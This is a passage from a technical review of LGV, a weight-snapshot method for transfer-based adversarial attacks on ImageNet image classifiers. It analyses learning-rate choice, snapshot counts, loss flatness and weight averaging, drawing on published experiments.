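The strongest L-infinity attack combined LGV with momentum and input diversity. Its average success was 81.6%, compared with 70.9% for LGV alone, and it reached 78.6% on Inception v1 and 45.4% on Inception v3. The gain of 10.7 points is larger than the sum of the gains from adding each technique separately. Under the L2 limit, adding only input diversity worked better.

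An attacker can also apply LGV to several independently trained networks. Gubri tried this with one to five ResNet-50s, collecting a set of snapshots from each and averaging one gradient per set at every step. For every number of networks and under both limits, this worked better than attacking the original networks with the same number of gradients. It also worked better than LGV on a single network. Snapshots from one run seem to vary in ways that separately trained networks do not, and vice versa. However, five networks require five times the training and five gradients per step.

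### Why ghost networks and skip-gradient stop helping

Ghost networks and skip-gradient both helped the initial model considerably, so their failure with LGV is surprising. Gubri and colleagues suggest that both techniques are crude substitutes for moving the weights. They disturb the network's internal signals or gradients, which has roughly the same effect as slightly changing its weights. LGV already uses networks with different weights, so it doesn't need a substitute. Input diversity and momentum still help because they address different problems, sensitivity to image scale and erratic steps respectively.

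If this explanation is right, ghost networks and skip-gradient should make little difference to LGV. Ghost networks did make little difference, slightly lowering its success against every target under both limits.

Skip-gradient fits this explanation less well, because a technique that merely duplicated LGV would neither raise nor lower its success rate. Under the L-infinity limit, adding skip-gradient to LGV lowered success by 8 to 11 points on the ResNet targets and DenseNet-201, but raised it by 1.2 points on VGG19, 3.4 on Inception v1 and 6.4 on Inception v3. Under the L2 limit, it lowered success on all eight targets, by as much as 20 points on DenseNet-201. One possible reason is that both surrogates used the same factor of 0.2, and a milder factor might have harmed LGV less.

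Gubri's thesis also tests ghost networks on another surrogate that consists of many sets of weights. Cyclical stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (cSGLD) collects these weights from several separate valleys of the loss by repeatedly restarting the learning rate and adding noise during training. Ghost networks raised this surrogate's L-infinity success on all five targets, by 6 to 11 points, so they can still help when a surrogate already has many sets of weights.

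This result is still compatible with the explanation. Gubri found that cSGLD works mainly because it visits different valleys, and that taking more samples within each valley hardly helped. Ghost networks may have supplied variation close to each set of weights, which LGV already has plenty of. Skip-gradient again gave mixed results. It helped cSGLD on all five targets under the L-infinity limit, but under the L2 limit it helped on two and hurt on three.

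Better support comes from *Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023), which applied the same techniques to an ordinary ResNet-50 and to one trained with a strong form of SAM to make its loss flatter. Success rates were averaged over ten ImageNet targets at 4/255. Ghost networks added 10 points on the ordinary network but only about 4 on the flatter one, and skip-gradient added 11.5 and about 3. Momentum added 9 points on the ordinary network and 11 on the flatter one, and input diversity added 29 and 24. SAM training therefore removed most of the benefit of ghost networks and skip-gradient but little of the benefit of the other two, as the explanation predicts. The evidence is indirect because SAM changes more about a network than its flatness.

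Gubri and colleagues conclude from the 2022 comparison that variety among the models matters most for avoiding overfitting to the surrogate, and that LGV provides it more effectively than ghost networks. Variety can't be the whole explanation, since attacks from the averaged model, a single network, still fooled the ResNet-50 target on 84.9% of images under the L-infinity limit.

They also conclude that skip connections matter less for transfer than *Skip Connections Matter* claims. That paper argues that skip connections make it easy to craft highly transferable examples. LGV's large gains without special treatment of skip connections suggest that other properties of the surrogate matter more. But every surrogate in the comparison was a ResNet-50, which has many skip connections, so the experiment can't show how well LGV would work without them. Gubri and colleagues themselves suggest that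 skip connections may help by flattening the loss. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) repeats the claim from *Skip Connections Matter* and again recommends favouring the gradients that pass through skip connections.

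## How high the learning rate should be and how many snapshots are needed

Gubri and colleagues chose the standard LGV settings (ten extra epochs at a learning rate of 0.05, four snapshots per epoch) by varying one setting at a time. They measured transfer success on 2,000 ImageNet training images, repeated the measurements on test images, and found that the learning rate mattered most.

### The learning-rate sweep

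LGV gave reliable gains at learning rates between 0.01 and 0.1. The gains shrank quickly below 0.005 and above 0.1. The table shows attack success against the ResNet-50 target and the surrogate's accuracy on unaltered images.

| Learning rate | Transfer success | Surrogate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45% | 76% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 71% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 67% |
| 1 | 9% | 33% |
| 50 | Training fails numerically | – |

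Extra training at a rate of 0.1 lowers the surrogate's accuracy by nine points but doubles its attack success rate. At a rate of 1, the surrogate still classifies a third of the images correctly, but its attacks succeed far less often than the initial model's. A rate that is too low only wastes the extra training, so someone adapting LGV to a new network without stand-in targets would do better to err on the low side, and could treat a collapse in accuracy as a warning that the rate is too high.

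The best learning rate depends somewhat on the target. A rate of 0.05 suited the ResNet targets, but 0.1 worked best against Inception v1 and Inception v3 under both perturbation limits. Gubri and colleagues chose 0.05 for every target, which is half the initial rate of ordinary training.

A separate experiment in Gubri's thesis shows how much LGV's success depends on the high learning rate by comparing LGV against 40 snapshots collected for SWAG at a lower rate. Maddox and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 for SWAG on ImageNet. The table gives average success rates against the eight targets, calculated from the published success rates. The first two rows come from the main LGV experiment and the last two from the SWAG comparison.

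| Surrogate | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| Initial model with random noise added to its weights | 31.4% | 42.8% |
| 40 snapshots at the lower rate | 32.0% | 41.1% |
| 40 snapshots at 0.05 | 69.5% | 78.7% |

Snapshots collected at the lower rate were about as good as random noise, so saving weights during further training helps little by itself. Gubri and colleagues suppose that at small learning rates the snapshots' gradients stay too close to those of the initial model, so the attack still overfits to that model.

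The figure of 0.05 also depends on the batch size. In Mandt and colleagues' formula, the spread of the weights depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size, so a larger batch needs a higher rate for the same spread. In *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) also trained for ten epochs at 0.05, but their ImageNet batches had 1,024 images instead of LGV's 256. By this formula, that is equivalent to a rate of 0.0125 at LGV's batch size, near the lower end of the reliable range.

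### Three meanings of "high"

Gubri and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a learning rate can be high:

- It is the highest rate at which the weights stay in their current minimum.
- It is the highest rate at which the weights jump between different minima without training becoming chaotic.
- It is the highest rate at which training is chaotic but the numbers do not yet overflow.

They place LGV in the second category. The collapse at a learning rate of 1, which they attribute to chaos, rules out the third, and numerical overflow appears only at a rate of 50, a thousand times the one they chose. Their evidence against the first is that the training loss jumped from 0.95 to 3.1 during the first extra epochs and that accuracy fell by 5.31 percentage points between the initial model and the ensemble of snapshots.

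A jump in the loss is weak evidence that the weights have left a minimum, because a larger learning rate raises the loss even when they stay in the same one. In the one-dimensional bowl that Mandt and colleagues analyse, with curvature $h$, noise variance $c$ and batch size $S$, the average rise in loss above the minimum is half the curvature times the variance of the weights:

$$\tfrac12\,h\cdot\frac{\eta c}{2Sh}=\frac{\eta c}{4S}.$$

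The curvature cancels, so the rise in loss is proportional to the learning rate, however sharp or flat the bowl is. Ordinary training ended at a rate of 0.00001, and LGV uses a rate 5,000 times higher, so the loss should rise a lot even if the weights never leave the bowl. However, under this model the loss would climb to a plateau, whereas a spike comes back down.

The stability limit is a better reason to think that the weights leave their starting point. The weights can settle only where the largest curvature is below a limit, which is $2/\eta$ without momentum and $3.8/\eta$ with momentum of 0.9. At a learning rate of 0.05, the limit with momentum is 76. Gubri and colleagues measured a largest curvature of 558 at the initial model, so the weights should move away in the direction where curvature is largest.

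By the same rule, the initial model becomes unstable at a learning rate of $3.8/558$, or about 0.007. This falls between 0.005, below which LGV's gains shrink quickly, and 0.01, where they become reliable. At a rate of 0.001, the curvature limit is 3,800 and the weights can stay where they are, which would explain why low-rate snapshots are little better than random noise. The match could be a coincidence, because the rule assumes a quadratic loss and noiseless gradients, and the largest curvature of individual LGV snapshots averaged 168, which is also above the limit of 76.

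### Whether the weights reach a different minimum

The weights can leave a sharp spot without reaching a different minimum. One way to check whether two sets of weights are in different minima is to measure the loss along the straight line between them. If the loss rises and then falls, there is a barrier between them.

Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Heuristics*, ran this check on a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. The learning rate repeatedly fell from 0.05 to almost zero and then jumped back. They compared the weights from just before different jumps and found barriers between some of them. They found none in a run whose learning rate only fell.

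Gotmare and colleagues found curved paths of low loss even between pairs of weights separated by a loss barrier on the straight line. When they plotted the loss over a plane containing one such pair and the bend in the path between them, the two points did not appear to lie in separate basins. They concluded that describing these restarts as escapes from local minima might be an oversimplification.

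Gubri and colleagues measured the loss along the line from LGV's averaged model to the initial model. The loss looks flat for about the first half of the line and rises steeply only beyond the initial model, after a further fifth of the line's length. They mention no barrier between the two models. The averaged model was also slightly more accurate than the ensemble of snapshots. This would be surprising if high barriers separated the snapshots, because their average would probably lie on one.

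Movement within one valley is a simpler explanation than jumps between minima, and it fits this evidence better. On this account, the high learning rate pushes the weights out of a narrow part of the valley, and they then move around a wider part. Gubri's thesis also presents LGV as a way to explore a single neighbourhood, whereas other methods collect networks from several. The distinction matters little for choosing a learning rate, since the success rates are the same under either account.

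### Trajectory length, snapshots and attack steps

Three numbers in LGV are easy to confuse:

- The length of the trajectory is the number of extra epochs. It determines how much training the attacker pays for and how far the weights can travel.
- The number of snapshots is the number of epochs times the number saved per epoch. It determines the storage.
- The number of attack steps determines the computation per image, whatever the number of snapshots.

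When an attack uses one snapshot per step, the number of steps also limits how many snapshots can affect an image. A ten-step attack uses only ten of the 40, so saving more would not add variety to the snapshots used on any single image.

Gubri and colleagues found that attack success had levelled off by ten epochs and was nearly as high after five for most targets. In a separate sweep, saving two snapshots per epoch instead of four lowered success only slightly. Either reduction leaves 20 snapshots, but only the shorter run reduces training.

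| Extra epochs | Saved per epoch | Snapshots | Training passes | Storage | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 12.8 million | 4.1 GB | Standard setting |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 6.4 million | 2.0 GB | Close for most targets |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 12.8 million | 2.0 GB | Minor loss |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 6.4 million | 1.0 GB | Recommended when storage is limited |
| 10 | Average only | 1 | 12.8 million | 0.1 GB | 50.3% average, against 70.9% |

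The thesis recommends combining the two reductions when storage is tight, but the sweeps change only one setting at a time, so they don't show how much the combination lowers transfer success. They also can't fully separate the effect of trajectory length from that of the number of snapshots. A run of five epochs has both a shorter trajectory and fewer snapshots, and either could explain the small drop in transfer success. Comparing 20 snapshots from the first five epochs with 20 spread over ten would isolate the effect of length.

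### Storage

Forty ResNet-50 snapshots take up a modest 4 gigabytes of disk space, but the total grows in proportion to the size of the network and the number of starting networks. An attacker who applies LGV to five ResNet-50s needs about 20 gigabytes. Only one snapshot needs to be in the graphics card's memory at a time, and the attacker can use it on a whole batch of images before loading the next.

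An attacker with very little storage can keep only a running average of the weights and discard each snapshot. Under the L-infinity limit, attacks from the averaged model succeed 50.3% of the time, which preserves a little over half of LGV's gain over the initial model, but training takes just as long.

### Returns to more models

Some simple statistics suggest why going from 20 snapshots to 40 helps so little. Suppose that each snapshot's gradient consists of a part that is useful against the target and an error with variance $v$, and that the errors of any two snapshots have correlation $\rho$. Averaging $K$ gradients then leaves an error with variance

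$$v\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

If the errors are independent, $\rho$ is zero and doubling $K$ halves the variance. If $\rho$ is, say, 0.3, going from 20 to 40 snapshots only reduces the variance from $0.335v$ to $0.318v$, and it cannot fall below $0.3v$ however many are used. Snapshots from one run share a starting point and much of their history, so their errors are probably correlated. The errors of separately trained networks should be less correlated, which would explain why applying LGV to several ResNet-50s worked better than applying it to one.

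More models can help even when they all come from one run. Li, Guo and colleagues fit a Gaussian distribution to the weights during fine-tuning and sample new networks from it, so they can add models without further training. On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the average success rate against ten target models rose with the number of sampled networks. This supports their choice to sample new networks at every attack step instead of reusing a fixed set.

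Later experiments with separately trained networks measure the gain from adding surrogates more precisely. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates the number of models used at each step from the number used over the whole attack. Its attacks used momentum, ten steps and a perturbation limit of 16/255. The first three rows below give average success against four defended models, and the last three against eight targets that include those four.

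| Models available | Models per step | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 30.8% |
| 4 | 3, changing | 35.1% |
| 4 | 4 | 35.2% |
| 4 | 4 | 72.6% |
| 20 | 4, changing | 88.4% |
| 20 | 20 | 93.2% |

When four models were available, using three at a time worked as well as using all four. With 20 available, changing the subset at each step gave about three quarters of the gain from using all 20 at once, with a fifth of the computation. LGV uses one model per step, the fewest possible, and 40 over the whole attack.

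Results from Yang and colleagues also support LGV's practice of shuffling the snapshots and going through them in order. When they used two of the 20 models per step, the success rate was 85.5% when sampling without replacement and 83.5% with replacement. Sampling without replacement guarantees that the attack uses all 20 models.

They then increased the number of available models from 4 to 40, still using four per step. Success rose markedly up to 20 models and more slowly after that. The sampling may explain part of the slowdown. If each step draws a new random set of four models, as in their published algorithm, a ten-step attack uses on average about 18 of 20 available models but only about 26 of 40.

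Other measurements differ on when adding surrogates stops helping. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) reports attacks on a small vision transformer, whose architecture differs from that of the convolutional networks in the LGV experiments. Adding randomly chosen surrogates one by one, up to 20, brought negligible gains beyond five. Three surrogates picked with the paper's selection method, FiT, scored higher than all 20 together.

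Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, found no such early limit. They attacked ensembles of 1 to 64 varied networks at a limit of 8/255, and success followed

$$\text{success rate}=\alpha\log K+C,$$

where $K$ is the number of models and the constants $\alpha$ and $C$ depend on the target and other conditions. Each doubling therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, so going from 32 models to 64 helps as much as going from one to two. The formula must fail eventually, since success cannot exceed 100%.

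Their attacks were targeted, meaning that the target model had to predict a particular wrong label. This is much harder than causing any error, so success starts lower and has more room to grow. With 40 snapshots, LGV's untargeted attack already fooled the ResNet-50 target on 95% of images, so more snapshots could add at most five points. It fooled Inception v3 on only 25%, which leaves much more room for improvement, but a surrogate with a different architecture may help more than extra snapshots of the same ResNet-50. Yang and colleagues found that four networks from different families generally made a better surrogate than four from the same family.

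## Whether the snapshots lie in a flatter region

Gubri and colleagues argue that LGV works partly because a high learning rate moves the weights to a flatter region of the loss, and adversarial examples crafted with weights from that region are more likely to fool other models. The loss is flat in weight space if it changes little as the weights change, and flat in input space if it changes little as the image changes. Only flatness in input space bears directly on transfer, so the argument also needs evidence that flatness in weight space leads to flatness in input space.

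### The surrogate-target misalignment hypothesis

The idea extends Izmailov and colleagues' point that a network in a wide valley of the training loss can still have low test error when the two surfaces are shifted relative to each other. Gubri and colleagues suppose that a similar shift occurs in input space, where the target's loss is roughly a shifted copy of the surrogate's. An attack moves an image to a maximum of the surrogate's loss. If that maximum is broad, the image should still have a high loss on the target, but if it is narrow, the shift can leave the image where the target's loss is low. They call this the surrogate-target misalignment hypothesis.

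For example, suppose an image can move only along a line, with position $u$, and the surrogate's loss has two peaks. The loss is $10-40(u-2)^2$ on the narrow peak, $6-4(u+2)^2$ on the broad one, and zero wherever both expressions are negative. The target has the same two peaks, shifted sideways. An attacker who reaches the top of a peak on the surrogate gets the following loss on the target.

| Shift | Narrow peak | Broad peak |
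|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 9.6 | 5.96 |
| 0.3 | 6.4 | 5.64 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |

At a shift of 0.5, the image from the narrow peak has no effect, because its loss is zero and the target is certain of the true label. The image from the broad peak lowers the target's probability for the true label to 0.7%. For shifts below one third, however, the image from the narrow peak works better. A broad peak helps only when the shift is large compared with the width of the narrow peak.

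A completely flat loss would have no gradient to follow, so Gubri and colleagues do not expect every kind of flatness to help.

### Curvature and random directions in weight space

To compare flatness in weight space, Gubri and colleagues estimated the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and trace on 10,000 training images. They also moved each network up to a distance of 100 along each of the same ten random directions. The last column of the table uses the trace to calculate the expected rise in loss, which is $\tfrac12 r^2$ times the average curvature for a move of length $r$.

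| Network | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | Rise in loss at distance 100 | Rise expected from the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 558 ± 57 | 16,258 ± 725 | 6.67 | 3.2 |
| Single snapshots | 168 ± 127 | 4,295 ± 517 | 1.12 | 0.84 |
| Averaged model | 30 ± 1 | 1,837 ± 70 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The initial model is the sharpest and the averaged model the flattest by all three measurements. A network that gives all 1,000 labels equal probability has a loss of 6.9, so a rise of 6.67 makes the initial model about as bad as guessing. The averaged model's loss barely changes over the same distance.

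The trace predicts the rise in loss well for the averaged model but predicts only about half of it for the initial model, whose loss therefore steepens farther from its weights. The snapshots' largest eigenvalues vary widely, so some snapshots may be much sharper than others.

Gubri and colleagues also used the displaced networks as surrogates. Adversarial examples from the averaged model had a higher loss on the targets than those from the initial model, under both perturbation limits and on targets with other architectures. None of the ten random directions improved transfer when the attack used one displaced network throughout, and random noise helps only when the attack draws new noise at each step.

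Flatness and transfer also rise together along the line from the initial model to the averaged one, but not exactly. For the ResNet targets, the best single surrogate lay between 15% and 54% of the way back from the averaged model to the initial one. Gubri and colleagues point out that the surrogate's loss looks flat there too, so this does not contradict their account. But something other than visible flatness must affect transfer within the flat stretch.

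### Rescaled weights and the learning rate

One objection to the Hessian measurements is that rescaling weights can change flatness without changing any prediction. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that such rescaling can alter both the largest eigenvalue and the trace.

The random-direction test has a similar problem. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017) warns that a network with large weights can look flat because a step of fixed length is small relative to its weights. Batch normalization makes this worse because it cancels any change in the overall scale of the weights feeding into it. Curvature falls with the square of that scale, so if the extra training did nothing but triple those weights, their contribution to the trace would fall ninefold, which is about the difference between the initial model and the averaged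 one.

Larger weights cannot explain why the averaged model is flatter than the snapshots. In each layer, the averaged weight vector is never longer than the snapshots' weight vectors are on average. Averaging therefore tends to shrink the weights, which should make the network look sharper. The comparison between the initial model and the snapshots is more doubtful, because the snapshots' weights could be larger than the initial model's.

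The usual remedy is filter normalization, which scales each part of the random displacement to the size of the weights it changes. Gubri and colleagues instead used displacements of the same length for all the networks. This may not matter much, because *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* reports that its conclusions about flatness in other networks were mostly the same without filter normalization.

The learning rate is another possible confounder. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) reports that networks trained at higher rates tend to be flatter, even where flatness does not help predict test error. The same pattern appeared when networks pretrained on images and text were fine-tuned on ImageNet, a setting closer to LGV's. The snapshots would therefore probably be flatter than the initial model even if flatness had nothing to do with transfer.

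### Loss maps around adversarial examples

The hypothesis concerns the loss as a function of the image, so Gubri and colleagues also mapped it in input space. A map can show only two dimensions, and an image has 150,528, so they chose a plane through three points: the original image $x$, an adversarial example $x_L$ crafted with LGV and another, $x_0$, crafted on the initial model. They constructed it as follows:

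1. Take the perturbation $u=x_L-x$ as the horizontal direction.
2. Take the other perturbation, $x_0-x$, and subtract the part of it that points along $u$:

$$v=(x_0-x)-\frac{\langle x_0-x,u\rangle}{\langle u,u\rangle}\,u .$$

3. Divide $u$ and $v$ by their lengths to get perpendicular directions $u'$ and $v'$ of length 1.
4. Compute the loss of each network on the images $x+au'+bv'$ for a grid of values of $a$ and $b$.

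The original image is at (0, 0). If both perturbations have length 3 and meet at an angle of 60°, the LGV example is at (3, 0) and the other is at (1.5, 2.6). Gubri and colleagues used the L2 attack because its limit on perturbation size forms a disc around the original image in any such plane. In this example, the disc has radius 3. They measured the losses across a plane for each of 500 test images and averaged them at each position.

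On the averaged maps, the initial model's loss has very sharp maxima that attract gradient ascent more strongly than the maxima LGV finds. The trajectory ensemble's loss is much smoother, and the LGV examples lie in a wide region of high loss. The contours on the ResNet-50 target's map have much the same shape as the ensemble's but are shifted, as the hypothesis requires.

The smoothness of the ensemble's map is weak evidence by itself, because averaging forty snapshots with sharp peaks in slightly different places would also give a smooth map. Comparisons between single networks avoid this problem, and in them Gubri and colleagues found the same order as in weight space, with the averaged model flattest, then single snapshots, then the initial model. Adding random noise to the initial model's weights, which improves transfer a little, also slightly flattened the loss around its adversarial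 examples.

The input-space maps are better evidence than the Hessian in one respect, because rescaling the weights without changing the network's outputs can change the Hessian but not the maps. The network's confidence can still affect the maps. Doubling all the logits leaves the predicted labels unchanged but roughly doubles the loss on a badly misclassified image, so some of the height of the initial model's peaks may reflect confidence.

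The evidence that the target's loss is a shifted copy of the surrogate's is more limited. Gubri and colleagues see shifted contours for other targets besides ResNet-50, but the match with ResNet-50 is especially good, and they consider the assumption most reasonable for networks with the same or similar architectures. But LGV's gain in success rate was about as large for VGG19 as for ResNet-50. A broad maximum might also tolerate other differences between the losses, but then the explanation no longer depends on the shift.

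A plane through two adversarial examples also covers only directions that the attacks produced. Liu and colleagues found that different networks' gradients are nearly at right angles, which raises doubt about whether the losses are shifted copies of each other in the other dimensions. If the shift were small, the gradients would usually be similar, so either the shift is large compared with the features of the loss, or the networks differ in ways that a shift does not describe.

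### Whether flatness causes better transfer

Other experiments also link flatness to transfer. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) compared adversarial examples that were crafted on two surrogates and all fooled the surrogate they came from. Examples transferred better when the surrogate's loss around them was flatter, with a very strong rank correlation. The standard deviation of the loss around an example predicted transfer better than the slope of the loss did.

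In *Going Further*, Gubri and colleagues tracked flatness and transfer through the ordinary training of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. They cut the learning rate tenfold after 50 and 100 epochs. At each cut, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and trace fell abruptly and transfer success peaked. As training continued, the network slowly became sharper and the average transfer success rate fell from 67.7% at epoch 54 to 56.6% at the end. When they made a single cut at a different epoch, the peak in transfer moved with it.

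This experiment is useful evidence because flatness and transfer both increased just after a cut in the learning rate, whereas LGV raises the rate. A high learning rate therefore cannot be the only reason that flatness and transfer increase together. But cutting the rate also lets the weights descend further into the valley, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of flatness.

Gubri and colleagues also tested SWA, which tends to find flatter regions of the loss, by averaging weights from the last quarter of ordinary training. On ImageNet, this raised average success against ten targets from 17.8% to only 20.8%, whereas LGV's averaged model more than doubled the initial model's success rate against a similar set of eight targets. The high learning rate may flatten the loss much more, or it may improve the surrogate in some other way. Training with SAM tests the effect of flatness more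 directly because it optimizes for flatness, and it also improves transfer.

Theory offers only conditional support. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, derive a bound that, in terms of the loss the attacker wants to raise, reads

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_t(x')\big]\;\ge\;\mathcal{L}_s(x_{\text{adv}})-\Psi-D .$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_s$ and $\mathcal{L}_t$ are the surrogate's and target's losses, $x'$ is a random image near the adversarial example $x_{\text{adv}}$, $\Psi$ measures how sharp the surrogate's loss is around that example, and $D$ is the greatest difference between the two models' losses nearby. If the surrogate's loss is 6, the sharpness term is 1 and the two losses differ by up to 5, the bound guarantees only that the target's loss is at least zero, which is always true. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*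 (2025) similarly finds that flatness improves the guarantee on transfer if the attacker can also control the difference between surrogate and target.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, dispute that flatter adversarial examples necessarily transfer better. They bound the gap between the surrogate's and target's losses by three terms, which depend on the difference between the models, the size of the surrogate's gradient and its second derivatives at the adversarial example. They equate flatness with a small gradient, and show that an example can have a small gradient but large second derivatives.

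This objection is partly a matter of definition. The gradient is zero at the top of any smooth peak, however narrow, so the broad maximum that Gubri and colleagues hypothesize already requires low curvature, not just a small gradient. An upper bound also cannot show that transfer will fail, since the actual gap may be much smaller. The dependence on the difference between the models is still a limit, because flatness does not make the surrogate resemble the target.

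Zhang and colleagues describe a further problem, which they call deceptive flatness. The loss can be flat very close to an adversarial example but drop steeply just beyond, so that even a modest shift lowers it sharply. Measuring curvature at a single point would miss this. The LGV maps are more informative because they cover the whole disc of allowed perturbations within the plane.

On average, the snapshots lie in flatter regions than the initial model in both weight space and input space. Yet Gubri and colleagues found that a single snapshot is usually a worse surrogate than the initial model, and that none of the 40 consistently beats it. They conclude that factors other than flatness must contribute to LGV's success.

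## Why the averaged weights transfer better than single snapshots

Gubri and colleagues found that averaging the weights of forty snapshots gives a better surrogate than the initial model, even though single snapshots are usually worse than the initial model. Attacks using the averaged model fool the ResNet-50 target on 84.9% of images, compared with 45.3% for the initial model and 95.4% for the trajectory ensemble. On Inception v1, the rates are 31.5% for the averaged model, 10.4% for the initial model and 58.1% for the ensemble.

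The next table shows the share of LGV's gain that the averaged model keeps on each target. This share is the averaged model's improvement over the initial model divided by the ensemble's improvement, calculated from the published success rates.

| Target | Averaged model, L-infinity | Share of LGV's gain | Averaged model, L2 | Share of LGV's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.9% | 79% | 85.8% | 75% |
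| ResNet-152 | 63.9% | 61% | 68.0% | 58% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 62.1% | 61% | 67.0% | 57% |
| WideResNet-50 | 61.1% | 58% | 65.1% | 53% |
| DenseNet-201 | 44.2% | 52% | 48.4% | 45% |
| VGG19 | 42.4% | 50% | 47.0% | 46% |
| Inception v1 | 31.5% | 44% | 34.8% | 36% |
| Inception v3 | 12.2% | 35% | 15.8% | 23% |

The averaged model keeps most of the ensemble's gain when the target is another ResNet-50, but much less when the target has an unrelated architecture. The high share on ResNet-50 is partly a ceiling effect, because the ensemble already fools that target on 95% of images. But the share also falls steadily among the other targets, where the ensemble has more room to improve.

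### A model of noisy weights

The simplest explanation is that each snapshot contains noise from training and averaging removes it. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, work through the case of a single weight $w$ with loss $\tfrac12 hw^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. Each gradient equals $hw$ plus independent noise $\xi$ with variance $c$, so a step of SGD at learning rate $\eta$ gives

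$$w_{t+1}=(1-\eta h)\,w_t-\eta\,\xi_t .$$

The first term pulls the weight towards the minimum at zero and the second pushes it away at random. After many steps the two effects balance, and the variance $V$ of the weight stays the same from one step to the next:

$$V=(1-\eta h)^2V+\eta^2c\quad\Rightarrow\quad V=\frac{\eta c}{h(2-\eta h)} .$$

This requires $\eta h$ to be between 0 and 2. For small steps it reduces to Mandt and colleagues' formula, except that $c$ here is the noise variance for a whole batch. The average loss above the minimum, or excess loss, is

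$$\tfrac12 hV=\frac{\eta c}{2(2-\eta h)} .$$

Averaging $K$ independent snapshots divides the variance, and therefore the excess loss, by $K$. Suppose the learning rate is 0.05, the curvature is 10 and the noise variance is 1. A single snapshot has an average excess loss of 0.0167 and typically lies about 0.058 from the minimum. The average of 40 independent snapshots has an average excess loss of 0.0004 and typically lies about 0.009 from the minimum.

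Averaging also lowers the loss of real networks. Gubri and colleagues measured a test loss of 1.310 for the ensemble of snapshots and 1.128 for the averaged model. An ensemble's cross-entropy is never higher than the mean cross-entropy of its members, so the averaged model's loss is at least 0.18 below the snapshots' mean loss.

However, the initial model had an even lower test loss, 0.945, and is a much worse surrogate than the averaged model, so low loss on ordinary images is not enough to make a network a good surrogate. To explain transfer, the noise account also needs evidence that noise in the weights harms a surrogate. Gubri and colleagues provide some evidence, as transfer became steadily worse when they moved the averaged model's weights further in a fixed random direction. A single snapshot is also displaced from the averaged model, although its displacement is not random.

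### Correlated snapshots and uneven valleys

Averaging helps less than the model predicts when snapshots are correlated. In the one-weight case, two snapshots taken $T$ steps apart have correlation $(1-\eta h)^T$. LGV saves a snapshot every 1,250 steps, so with a curvature of $h = 10$ the snapshots would be nearly independent.

Most directions in a ResNet-50's weight space are far flatter than that. The average curvature of single snapshots is only about 0.00017, and momentum raises the effective learning rate to about 0.5. In a direction with this average curvature, consecutive snapshots then have a correlation of

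$$(1-0.5\times0.00017)^{1250}\approx0.90 .$$

Averaging 40 such snapshots leaves about 36% of the variance, roughly what averaging three independent snapshots would leave. If all 40 were independent, 2.5% would remain. This calculation ignores weight decay and assumes that the weights no longer depend on their starting point, which may not be true in the flattest directions.

*Training trajectories, mini-batch losses and the curious role of the learning rate* (Sandler, Zhmoginov and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar division in a quadratic model with many weights. In some directions the weights soon settle into random movement around the minimum, while in others they drift slowly towards it. Averaging therefore cancels most of the random movement across a valley but much less of the drift along it.

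The averaged model is less sharp than the single snapshots. The largest eigenvalue of its Hessian is 30, compared with an average of 168 for the snapshots. A quadratic loss could not produce this difference, because its curvature is the same everywhere.

An uneven valley could explain part of this difference. Hu and colleagues analyse the loss

$$f(w)=\tfrac12w^2+a(\sin w-w),\qquad 0<a<1,$$

which has its minimum at zero and curvature $1-a\sin w$. Near the minimum, the valley is flatter on the positive side than on the negative side. Noisy training at a constant rate wanders further up the flatter side, so the long-run mean of the weight is positive:

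$$\mathbb{E}[w]=a\,(1-\mathbb{E}[\cos w])>0 .$$

Averaging more snapshots does not remove this offset, which Hu and colleagues present as a limitation because the average misses the minimum. For an attacker, it may be useful because it places the averaged weights where the loss is flatter. Sandler and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that averaging favours the flatter part of a valley.

The effect is small in this example. If $a$ is 0.5 and the weight has a variance of about 1, the mean is near 0.2, where the curvature is only about 10% lower than at the minimum. The valleys around LGV's snapshots would have to be much more uneven to explain why the largest eigenvalue falls more than fivefold.

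### The gradient at the averaged weights

Transfer attacks use the gradient with respect to the image, so the averaged model should be a good substitute for the ensemble if its image gradient is close to the snapshots' mean gradient. Gubri and colleagues show that this holds when the snapshots are close together, by the same reasoning that Izmailov and colleagues applied to predicted probabilities. Let $g(w)=\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x;y,w)$ be the image gradient, and let the matrix $J$ hold its derivatives with respect to the weights, taken at the average $\bar w$. For small deviations $\Delta_k=w_k-\bar w$,

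$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}g(w_k)\approx g(\bar w)+J\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k\Big)=g(\bar w),$$

because the deviations sum to zero.

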